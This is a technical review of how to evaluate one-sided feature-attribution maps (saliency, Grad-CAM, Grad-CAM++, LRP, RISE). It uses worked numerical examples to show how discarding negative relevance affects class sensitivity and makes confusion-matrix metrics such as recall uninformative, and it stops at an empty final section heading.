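# Evaluation metrics for feature-attribution maps that assign only positive relevance

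## What the sign of an attribution means

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and scores every feature of the input, such as each pixel or patch of an image or each token of a text. A feature's score is called its relevance, and the scores arranged in the shape of the input form an attribution map. People mostly view these maps as heatmaps laid over the input, and use them to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence or has learned a shortcut from its training data.

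Signed attribution methods can give a feature negative relevance, meaning that it counted against the output. One-sided methods, such as standard saliency maps and Grad-CAM (a popular method for image classifiers), return only zero or positive scores. Researchers often evaluate both kinds of map with the same metrics, but several of those metrics add up negative relevance, which a one-sided map cannot contain.

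### One class score at a time

An image classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand scores for every picture, and an attribution map explains one of them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as requiring a model, an input and a chosen class. The chosen class, called the target class, is usually the one the model predicted, but it need not be. A photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat", and the dog's ear may well count for the first label and against the second.

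The usual reading of the sign goes back at least to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Their method, LRP, passes the classifier's output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. A pixel with positive relevance contributes evidence that the class is present, and one with negative relevance contributes evidence that it is absent. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text, describes an input with zero relevance as uninvolved in the decision.

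Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, show all three readings in one picture. They trained networks to recognise 57 people by their walk, then coloured the measured curves of each stride. Hot colours mark where the movement supported the identification, cold colours where it contradicted it, and black where it made no difference.

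The sign of an attribution can reveal mistakes that its size does not. *TRACE* (2026) examines models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, and explains the difference between their yes and no scores. Audio with positive relevance pushed the model toward yes, and audio with negative relevance pushed it toward no. On questions about ordering where the right answer was yes, the net relevance of the event in question was +0.166 when the models answered correctly and −0.026 when they did not. Where the right answer was no, it was −0.051 for correct answers and +0.112 for wrong ones. These averages over several models are small, but their sign changes with the correctness of the answer, and taking absolute values would have hidden that change.

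### Four features, three maps

A model small enough to check by hand makes the loss easy to see. Let

f = 3a + b − 2c + 0d

and let all four inputs equal 1, so that f = 2. To work out what each input contributed, one needs something to compare it with. This is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For images it could be an all-black picture, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests in introducing the method called Integrated Gradients. Here the baseline is zero for every feature, and f is then 0 as well. Each contribution is simply the weight times the input, which gives the signed map (3, 1, −2, 0).

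These numbers add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property completeness. Deleting features confirms the individual scores. Setting c to zero raises the output from 2 to 4, so c was lowering it by 2. Setting d to zero does not change the output.

Different attribution methods give different answers for real networks, but *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that five well-known methods coincide when the model is linear: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the removal of one feature at a time. With the baseline fixed, all five give (3, 1, −2, 0) for this model, so these values can serve as the correct map.

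The two common ways to remove negative values from an attribution map are to set them to zero, which gives a rectified map, and to take the absolute value or square of every value, which gives a magnitude map.

| Feature | Signed map | Rectified map | Magnitude map |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The rectified map gives c and d the same score, so a reader cannot tell from it that c cut the output in half while the model ignores d. The magnitude map separates them but ranks c second, above b. Anyone who takes positive relevance to mean support will conclude that c helped the output twice as much as b did. A reader who knows that the scores are magnitudes can avoid that mistake, but still cannot tell from the map whether c raised or lowered the output.

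Passing the completeness check is no evidence that a map has its signs right, because a one-sided map can be rescaled until it adds up to 2 again. Bach and colleagues considered a rule of this kind for a linear classifier. It divides the output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the four features, it gives 2 × (3, 1, 2, 0) / 6, or roughly (1, 0.33, 0.67, 0). This map satisfies completeness exactly, but c still looks like support. The rule gives every feature the sign of the prediction (or zero), which Bach and colleagues call "not a realistic interpretation" for many classification problems.

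Ancona and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and concluded that inputs can contain evidence against the target class and that signed methods can report it correctly. Rectifying can therefore discard useful information outside toy examples too. On handwritten digits, removing pixels with negative relevance raised the target class's score, as it should. But on Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly, and their maps were speckled with noise. This partly justifies one-sided methods, because a sign that is often wrong may be less useful than no sign, at least to someone who only wants to know where to look.

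### What the sign depends on

The sign of a feature's attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline for c changes from 0 to 1 and the other three stay at 0, the output at the new baseline is −2, the difference to explain is 4, and the correct signed map becomes (3, 1, 0, 0), because c no longer differs from its baseline. This map is identical to the rectified map, which is therefore complete and correct under the new baseline, even though under the old one it leaves out the only evidence against the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that authors should report the baseline along with the map.

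The choice of output can also flip the sign of a feature's relevance. Classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then usually apply softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose two classes start with equal logits, and a feature raises the logit of the target class by 1 and the logit of its rival by 3. Its relevance to the target logit is +1. But the probability of the target class falls from 50% to about 12%, so its relevance to the probability is negative. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. They point out that negative relevance on the target object itself therefore doesn't necessarily mean the map is bad, which is a problem for any metric that automatically counts it as an error.

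### The classification metrics that attribution borrows

Many of the numbers that researchers use to grade attribution maps come from ordinary classification, where they describe how often a yes-or-no classifier is right. Take a spam filter that receives 100 messages, 40 of them spam. It flags 36 messages, of which 30 really are spam. "Positive" here means flagged, and there are four possible outcomes:

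- 30 true positives (TP), spam that the filter flags
- 6 false positives (FP), legitimate messages that it flags
- 10 false negatives (FN), spam that it lets through
- 54 true negatives (TN), legitimate messages that it lets through

| Metric | Formula | Meaning here | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged messages that are spam | 30/36 = 0.83 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of spam that the filter flags | 30/40 = 0.75 |
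| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of legitimate mail that gets through | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of spam that gets through | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.79 |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to one, so reporting both is redundant. A high recall also means little unless we know whether the filter ever lets anything through. A filter that flags all 100 messages has a recall of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, but its specificity is 0 and its precision is 0.40, which is the share of spam in the mail.

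Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied all of these formulas to attribution maps, replacing counts of messages with amounts of positive and negative relevance. To do this, they needed to know where positive and negative relevance should fall. That is harder to determine than whether a message is spam, which a person can check by reading it.

### Grading without an answer key

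A correct attribution map would show what the model used, but people ask for an explanation because they don't know what the model used, so they can't check whether the map is correct. Cai and colleagues call this the "paradox of explanation evaluation". The problem is worse because attribution methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

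Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. An attribution map should show the features that influence the prediction, even when they are irrelevant to the label, so labelling the data more carefully does not solve the problem either.

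The features that are informative in the data can differ from those a model uses, even in a dataset that researchers design themselves. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution maps against all the informative objects would have penalised a correct map for leaving out the centre. For real-world data, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls a ground-truth explanation "fundamentally ill-defined".

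So researchers use substitutes, of which three recur:

- Annotated masks mark the pixels of the objects that ought to matter, as in the dataset that Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built from questions about computer-rendered shapes.
- Mosaics are test inputs tiled from several images or sentences, some of the target class and some not, so that evidence for the target class should lie in known tiles; *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) uses them for images.
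- Networks whose weights researchers set by hand, such as those in *AttributionLab*, use known features by construction.

Evaluating with masks or mosaics requires an assumption about which parts of an image a sensible model would use as evidence. Arras and colleagues chose rendered scenes with a plain background because this assumption often fails for photographs. For example, a classifier may detect sheep in a photograph that shows only a grassy hillside.

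*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) recalls the well-known case of a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow is faithful, but anyone who grades it by how well it covers the animal will give it a very low score.

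The opposite error is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They say the same of labels that people provide, which is a problem for hand-drawn masks. There is no agreed replacement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model.

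One-sided maps probably do better on plausibility than they deserve, because they cannot show a patch of negative relevance in the middle of the dog that would need explaining. Their faithfulness is harder to judge, partly because removing negative values can hide errors. Suppose a faulty method gives the four-feature model the map (3, 1, 0, −2), wrongly assigning negative relevance to d, which the model ignores, and none to c, which should have it. Rectified, this becomes (3, 1, 0, 0), the same as the rectified version of the correct map. Any metric that uses only the rectified map must give the two the same score. The lack of negative values also limited Fresz and colleagues, who could compute their full set of metrics for only four of the methods they tested. They had to grade the others, which give no negative relevance, on precision alone.

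## How attribution methods lose negative relevance

Most one-sided maps come from computations that produce negative numbers. An absolute value, a square or a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) then removes them. If this is the last step, anyone with the code can leave it out. If it comes earlier, it also changes the remaining scores, and the map may stop depending on the class it is supposed to explain.

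### Gradient saliency and the absolute value

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced what are now the standard saliency maps. It starts from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient of the class score S, which gives the rate at which S changes as each pixel value increases.

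The gradient has a sign. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so each pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues combine them into one score:

M(i, j) = max over the three colours of |∂S/∂x(i, j, colour)|

If the derivatives for a pixel's three colour channels are +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, its saliency is 0.5. The absolute value removes the minus sign and the maximum discards the other two channels, so the map doesn't show that their derivatives had the opposite sign.

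Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the score, and expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in an ImageNet competition, and for that task it did not matter whether a pixel's influence was positive or negative.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. This average keeps the gradient's sign, but two variants lose it because one averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance. For a pixel whose gradient is −2 in every noisy copy, the first gives 4 and the second gives 0.

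Leaving out the absolute value would produce a signed map, but its signs would not show which pixels counted for or against the class. The gradient describes how the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, whereas a contribution compares the pixel's actual value with a baseline. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used took images centred on zero, so a dark pixel could have a negative value. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, a pixel with a value of −1 and a gradient of −2 contributes (−2) × (−1) = +2, so it supports the class by being dark even though its gradient is negative.

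Ancona and colleagues call these two quantities local and global attributions. They illustrate the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an additional dollar would earn more there. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first ranks higher. In the four-feature example, the gradient and the contributions were the same only because every input equalled 1. Turning a gradient into contributions requires multiplying it by the input or using a method such as Integrated Gradients that does something similar.

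### Grad-CAM and the final ReLU

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM. Both work on the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose output is a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel k responds to some visual pattern, and its activation Aₖ(i, j) shows how strongly the pattern appears at a location. In the networks that CAM was designed for, the class score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages over all Z locations:

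S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives one number per location, and these numbers make up the map:

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The average of this map is the class score. The map has negative values wherever channels with negative weights are active enough.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks without this special final layer. They replaced the weights with averaged gradients and added a ReLU:

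wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The weights can still be negative, and so can the weighted sum. Only the ReLU at the end makes the map one-sided. Take two channels with weights +1 and −2, and three locations:

| Location | Activations | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | (3, 1) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Counter-evidence | (1, 2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
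| Empty background | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The second location is the most influential of the three, but in the Grad-CAM map it looks the same as empty background. If a CAM network had only these three locations, its class score would be their average, −2/3. The map shows only the one location that supports the class, so a reader can't tell from it why the score is negative.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted to show only features with a positive influence on the class, and because they thought negative locations probably belonged to other categories in the image. They add that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class and locate objects less accurately. They measured localization by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 15% of the map's maximum and comparing it with the object's true position. On ImageNet photographs,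 the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

It isn't obvious why the difference is so large. A negative location is already below 15% of a positive maximum, so the threshold should remove it with or without the ReLU. Rescaling may be part of the cause. Programs often stretch a map to run from 0 to 1 before using it, which would turn the values 1, −3 and 0 in the table into 1, 0 and 0.75. Empty background would then look like fairly strong support. If something like this happened, moving the zero point caused the error, and keeping zero fixed could have prevented it.

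The same experiment also shows that this kind of localisation test depends little on the sign of the derivatives. When Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative, so that evidence against the class counted as evidence for it, the error fell slightly, to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test cannot fully measure whether a map separates one class from another.

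### Grad-CAM++ and the earlier ReLU

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted better maps for images that contain several objects of the same class. Their method computes the weight of each channel differently:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i, j) · ReLU( ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) )

The α coefficients give some locations more weight than others. The ReLU now applies to each derivative before the sum. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer positive gradients because these indicate features that increase the class score rather than suppress it.

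Suppose that all the derivatives in the second channel are negative. Grad-CAM++ then gives the channel a weight of 0 instead of −2, and if we ignore the α, the map for the three locations is 3, 1 and 0. The location with counter-evidence had a weighted sum of −3, which Grad-CAM sets to 0, but it now has a positive score. Grad-CAM++ can therefore display evidence against the class as support for it.

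In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue that the α coefficients in Grad-CAM++ can be ignored with little loss. They computed these coefficients for VGG-16, a widely used image network, on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all were close to one half. In one example, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant factor disappears when the map is rescaled, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. A few coefficients were far from one half, the lowest below −1 million, because the formula for α divides by a number that can come close to zero. A negative α can make a channel's weight negative despite the ReLU on the derivatives, so the method still needs a second ReLU at the end to guarantee a map with no negative values.

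### Positive rules inside the network

As LRP works its way back through the network, a rule decides at each neuron how to divide the relevance among the neuron's inputs. Input i with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions, including negative ones. The positive rule, which the literature calls LRP-α1β0 or the z⁺-rule, counts only the positive ones:

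Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₘ [aₘwₘⱼ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Here [ ]⁺ means that negative numbers become zero, and m runs over all the inputs of neuron j. The names α and β refer to a more general rule that multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +4, +1 and −3, and has a relevance of 2 to pass on:

| Rule | Input giving +4 | Input giving +1 | Input giving −3 | Sum |
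|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

All three conserve relevance, so the sum again doesn't show that anything is missing. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses the positive rule for layers that follow a ReLU and other rules for the remaining layers. None of these rules can produce negative shares. Ancona and colleagues say the method assumes that the input contains no negative evidence.

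The positive rule gives every feature the same sign as the class score, so a negative score makes the whole map negative. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) saw entire maps flip from positive to negative when they replaced the weights of a network's last layer with random numbers.

Guided Backpropagation can produce maps with negative values even though it discards negative gradients throughout the network. It applies a ReLU to the gradient at every layer during the backward pass, but then multiplies the result by the first layer's weights, which can be negative. A map with both positive and negative values therefore doesn't prove that the method preserved evidence against the class.

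### Scores that are never negative

Some methods produce no negative scores at any step because they measure something that cannot be negative. RISE covers the image with many random masks, records the probability of the target class each time, and gives each pixel roughly the average probability over the masks that left it visible. Suppose the average is 0.6 when a pixel is visible and 0.8 when it is hidden. The pixel lowers the probability, but its score is still +0.6. An irrelevant pixel in the same image might score 0.7. RISE ranks the two correctly, but its map has no zero point separating pixels that raise the probability from those that lower it.

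Other methods search for the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score high, and produce a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The search leaves out both pixels that count against the class and irrelevant ones. Information-bottleneck attribution adds noise to the network's activations and measures how much information about each location must remain for the prediction to hold. This amount is never negative. Zhang and colleagues describe Grad-CAM, the optimised mask and the information bottleneck as designed to give only positive contributions, and they evaluated all three only on how well they found positive features.

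### Recovering the sign

Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can find counter-evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting map shows the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In the example with three locations, the weights become −1 and +2, and the new map is 0, 3 and 0. Subtracting it from the ordinary map gives a signed map of 1, −3 and 0, which are the values before the ReLU.

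Grad-CAM's standard output cannot contain negative relevance, although the underlying computation can. How far this holds for other methods depends on the step that removes the sign.

| Method | Step that removes negative values | Way to a signed map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Absolute value of the finished gradient | Multiply the raw gradient by the input |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU on the finished sum | Leave out the ReLU |
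| Grad-CAM++ | ReLU on every derivative | Go back to Grad-CAM's weights |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | Propagation rule at every layer | Choose another rule |
| RISE | None, but scores start from zero | Subtract the average probability over all masks |
| Optimised masks, information bottleneck | None, scores cannot be negative | Use a different method |

For Grad-CAM++ and LRP, making the change in the last column also amounts to using a different method, because it would alter the positive scores as well as restore the negative ones.

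### Same name, different sign

Readers often cannot tell from a method's name whether its maps are signed. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP with a version of the basic rule, which gives signed maps. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* used LRP with the positive rule on convolutional layers and a signed rule on the fully connected layers near the output. This mixture can still produce negative relevance, because the positive rule preserves the sign of the relevance it receives from the layers above. The same study computed SmoothGrad from gradients without the usual processing for display, so these maps were also signed. It then set every negative value to zero before scoring. Another study might use the name SmoothGrad for the squared version.

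Implementations of Grad-CAM differ in at least three ways. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam* explains that Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, has an option, relu_attributions, that controls whether the final ReLU is applied. The thread is about an all-zero map, and the reply suggests that the gradients may have been mostly negative. With the ReLU applied, such a map looks the same as one from a network that detected nothing. Lerma and Lucas found programs that remove negative gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does, but still label the result Grad-CAM. They also found some that explain the probability after softmax instead of the logit, which can reverse the sign of a feature's relevance.

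Even a written description may not match the maps that a study scored. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes saliency maps as showing the magnitude of the gradient. Its metric averages the share of positive relevance inside a mask and the share of negative relevance outside it, so a map without negative values can score at most 0.5. On chest X-rays whose masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, saliency scored about 0.50. A magnitude map could reach that score only by placing practically all of its relevance inside the mask. But when Cedro and Chlebus selected as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains, only 1% to 3% of them fell inside it. Signed maps with randomly scattered relevance would fit both results, because about 1.4% of the positive relevance would lie inside the mask and 98.6% of the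 negative relevance outside it, for an average of 0.5. Checking the smallest value in a few maps would classify a method more reliably than reading its name or description.

### When the map stops depending on the class

A map for "dog" and a map for "cat" should differ if the network uses different evidence for each. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested whether removing signs inside the computation destroys this difference. Using VGG-16, they made two maps for each photograph from the PASCAL VOC dataset, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest, and measured their similarity by the rank correlation between their edge patterns. A value near 1 means the maps show nearly the same thing.

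| Method | Removes signs before the final map? | Similarity between the two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values before the sum | Yes | 0.69 |
| Plain gradient | No | 0.44 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | 0.99 |
| LRP, basic rule | No | 0.59 |
| LRP, positive rule | Yes | 0.99 |

In each family, the version that keeps the signs until the end gives maps that differ more between classes. Grad-CAM has the lowest similarity, although its final map contains no negative values, so a one-sided map can still distinguish between classes. Removing the signs too early makes the maps more similar because, without negative weights to cancel them, channels that respond to any prominent object add up to an outline of everything in the picture. Applied to earlier layers of the network, the version of Grad-CAM with absolute values reached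 similarities of 0.94 to 0.99.

A second test used images that contain several kinds of object. In the usual version, a method makes a map for each class present and scores a hit if, for example, the brightest point of its "dog" map lies on a dog. Khakzar and colleagues added a version that uses the map for the top-scoring class for every class present. Accuracy should drop if a method's maps depend on the class. Grad-CAM's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 48.9%, while that of the variant with absolute values fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%. Khakzar and colleagues also randomised the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the last. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens, but the LRP positive rule was about as insensitive as Guided Backpropagation, a method already known to fail the test.

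Keeping the sign of relevance did not fully solve the problem. LRP's basic rule still had a considerable similarity of 0.59, and Khakzar and colleagues note that the plain gradient also seemed insensitive to the class on many images.

Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why the positive rule fails. Each layer's rule acts as a matrix that multiplies the relevance coming from the layer above. Under the positive rule, these matrices have no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so the relevance entering at the top affects only the overall strength, and possibly the sign, of the pattern that comes out at the bottom.

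A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose two classes start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer sends 60% of each neuron's relevance straight down and 40% to its neighbour. After one layer the classes have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three they have (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which are too similar to tell apart in a heatmap. Now suppose each layer sends 150% straight down and −50% to the neighbour. The total is still conserved, but the first class has (1.5, −0.5) after one layer, and the difference between the classes doubles at every layer, so negative entries in the matrices can preserve the information about the class.

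To see whether real networks behave this way, Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They propagated pairs of random relevance vectors from the top of each network and measured how closely each pair aligned at the bottom. For nearly all the methods with modified propagation rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For the positive rule, it was above 0.999999 even in the small network. In one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

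DeepLIFT was the exception among these methods. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed like the rest, which is good evidence that the negative terms had prevented this failure. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients avoid the problem because they use the ordinary gradient.

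Later results for LRP are more favourable. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) found that LRP with a mixture of rules and Grad-CAM both reliably placed relevance on the target-class tiles of a mosaic. Sixt and colleagues had already examined a similar mixture. On VGG-16, its maps responded to changes in the last layers, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker, while the fine detail within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem. These findings are compatible because a method needs only the right regional brightness to pick out the correct quarter of a mosaic. Users should be more cautious when using these maps to judge which details of an object mattered.

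### Negative evidence in real tasks

Losing negative relevance matters little if real inputs contain hardly any evidence against the target class. Ancona and colleagues tested whether such evidence exists, leaving out saliency maps and deep Taylor decomposition because neither can show it. For each of 1,000 inputs per dataset, they picked 100 random sets of n features, summed the relevance in each set, and removed the set to see how much the output changed. They repeated this for a range of set sizes on handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. For every signed method, the sums correlated almost perfectly with the changes in output for at least one set size. Their conclusion that inputs can contain negative evidence rests mainly on this result.

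The correlation alone is weaker support than it seems. All the sets in one comparison have the same size, so adding a constant to every feature's relevance raises every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. A map with no negative values could therefore score as well as a signed one. Their deletion test on handwritten digits is more direct evidence, and Selvaraju and colleagues saw the same effect in a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they slid a patch across the photograph, covering some regions increased the score for "tiger cat". They suggest that these regions may contain other, confusing classes.

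Whether a method gives the right sign depends on the model. For film reviews, Ancona and colleagues used a shallow network in which each word contributed almost independently of the others. All the methods agreed on this network and predicted the changes in output very well. On Inception V3, by contrast, the signs were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepSHAP, a signed method, even on a network they had built by hand. The network counts coloured pixels, and its softmax makes pixels of rival colours evidence against the target class. DeepSHAP found the pixels that mattered, but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It passed their accuracy threshold when they ignored the signs, but failed when they assessed positive and negative relevance separately.

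## Why recall and false-negative rates become constants

With mosaics, researchers know at least roughly where positive and negative relevance should fall. *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues, 2023) sorts relevance into true and false positives and negatives to grade attribution maps with the usual classification metrics. A map that assigns only positive relevance has no true or false negatives, so most of these metrics have the same value for a good map as for a useless one.

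### From a mosaic to a confusion matrix

The mosaics in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* are 2 × 2 grids of photographs. Two photographs show the target class, two come from other classes chosen at random, and all four are placed at random. Each photograph keeps its normal size of 224 × 224 pixels, so objects appear at the same scale as in training. Only the borders between the photographs look unnatural. Tests that black out pixels, by contrast, can produce images unlike anything the network was trained on, which makes it hard to tell whether the explanation or the damaged image caused a bad result.

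Suppose a mosaic contains two cats and two sports cars, and the target class is "tabby". All the relevance in the map falls into four cells:

| | On the target-class images (cats) | On the other images (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Size of negative relevance | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Fresz et al. and Mariotti et al. both define FN and TN as sums of negative values, without taking absolute values, so both terms are negative. For a map with 40 units of relevance in TP, 12 in FP, −25 in FN and −23 in TN, the formulas as written give a recall of 40/(40 − 25) = 2.67 and an accuracy of 17/4 = 4.25. The scores in both studies stay between 0 and 1, so their code presumably takes absolute values.

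Mariotti and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Each of their mosaics consists of two or four sentences joined by a separator token, with half of the sentences from the target class. Because sentences differ in length, the researchers divide each sentence's relevance by its number of tokens before adding it to a cell. Their TextFocus score is the accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

In a mosaic, recall is the share of the relevance on the target-class images that is positive. Its denominator, TP + FN, is all the relevance, positive or negative, that the method assigned to those images, so it depends on the method. The formulas look the same for a spam filter, but there the denominator of recall is the number of spam messages among the 100, which the filter cannot change.

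The four cells exclude features with zero relevance. Recall can therefore detect sign-based false negatives, where a method gives negative relevance to evidence for the target class, but not omission-based ones, where a feature that the model used receives too little relevance or none. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get perfect scores by assigning relevance to a single pixel. If that pixel lies on a cat, recall is 1, no matter how much of the cats the map leaves out. Detecting omissions requires knowing which features the model used, as Zhang and colleagues did when they measured recall against masks for networks they had constructed.

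### Where the evidence should lie

Mosaics require evidence for a class to lie mainly in images of that class. This is a weaker requirement than hand-drawn masks impose. For example, if a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, a faithful map can score well in a mosaic as long as the snow is in the wolf tiles.

Mariotti and colleagues describe two ways the assumption can still fail. Evidence can be shared between classes, as when a favourable film review criticises parts of the film, or missing, as when a sentence has the wrong label. Classes that look alike also share evidence. If the model confuses two classes, a map that reflects the model faithfully will put positive relevance on the wrong tiles and get a low score.

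To reduce this last problem, Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that the model had classified correctly. They also tested only misclassified sentences, using tweets labelled by emotion, and the scores were lower and varied more but were still high. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) changed the network itself, giving each tile its own classification head. The other tiles cannot influence that head, so any relevance on them is certainly wrong.

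FN and TN require the further assumption that the other images contain evidence against the target class, which Mariotti and colleagues state explicitly. This is reasonable for a model that only distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, because whatever supports one label counts against the other. It is harder to defend for a network with 1,000 classes. The sports cars may have no effect on the logit for "tabby", in which case a correct map gives them zero relevance, FP and TN are both 0, and specificity is 0/0. In the networks that Rao and colleagues modified, a correct map should always give the other images zero relevance, so any relevance counted as a true negative there is an error.

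Explaining the probability after softmax makes the assumption more plausible, since anything that raises the logit for "sports car" lowers the probability of "tabby". But a cat photograph can contain real evidence against "tabby", such as a car under the cat. A method that correctly gives the car negative relevance is then scored as having a false negative.

### What remains without negative relevance

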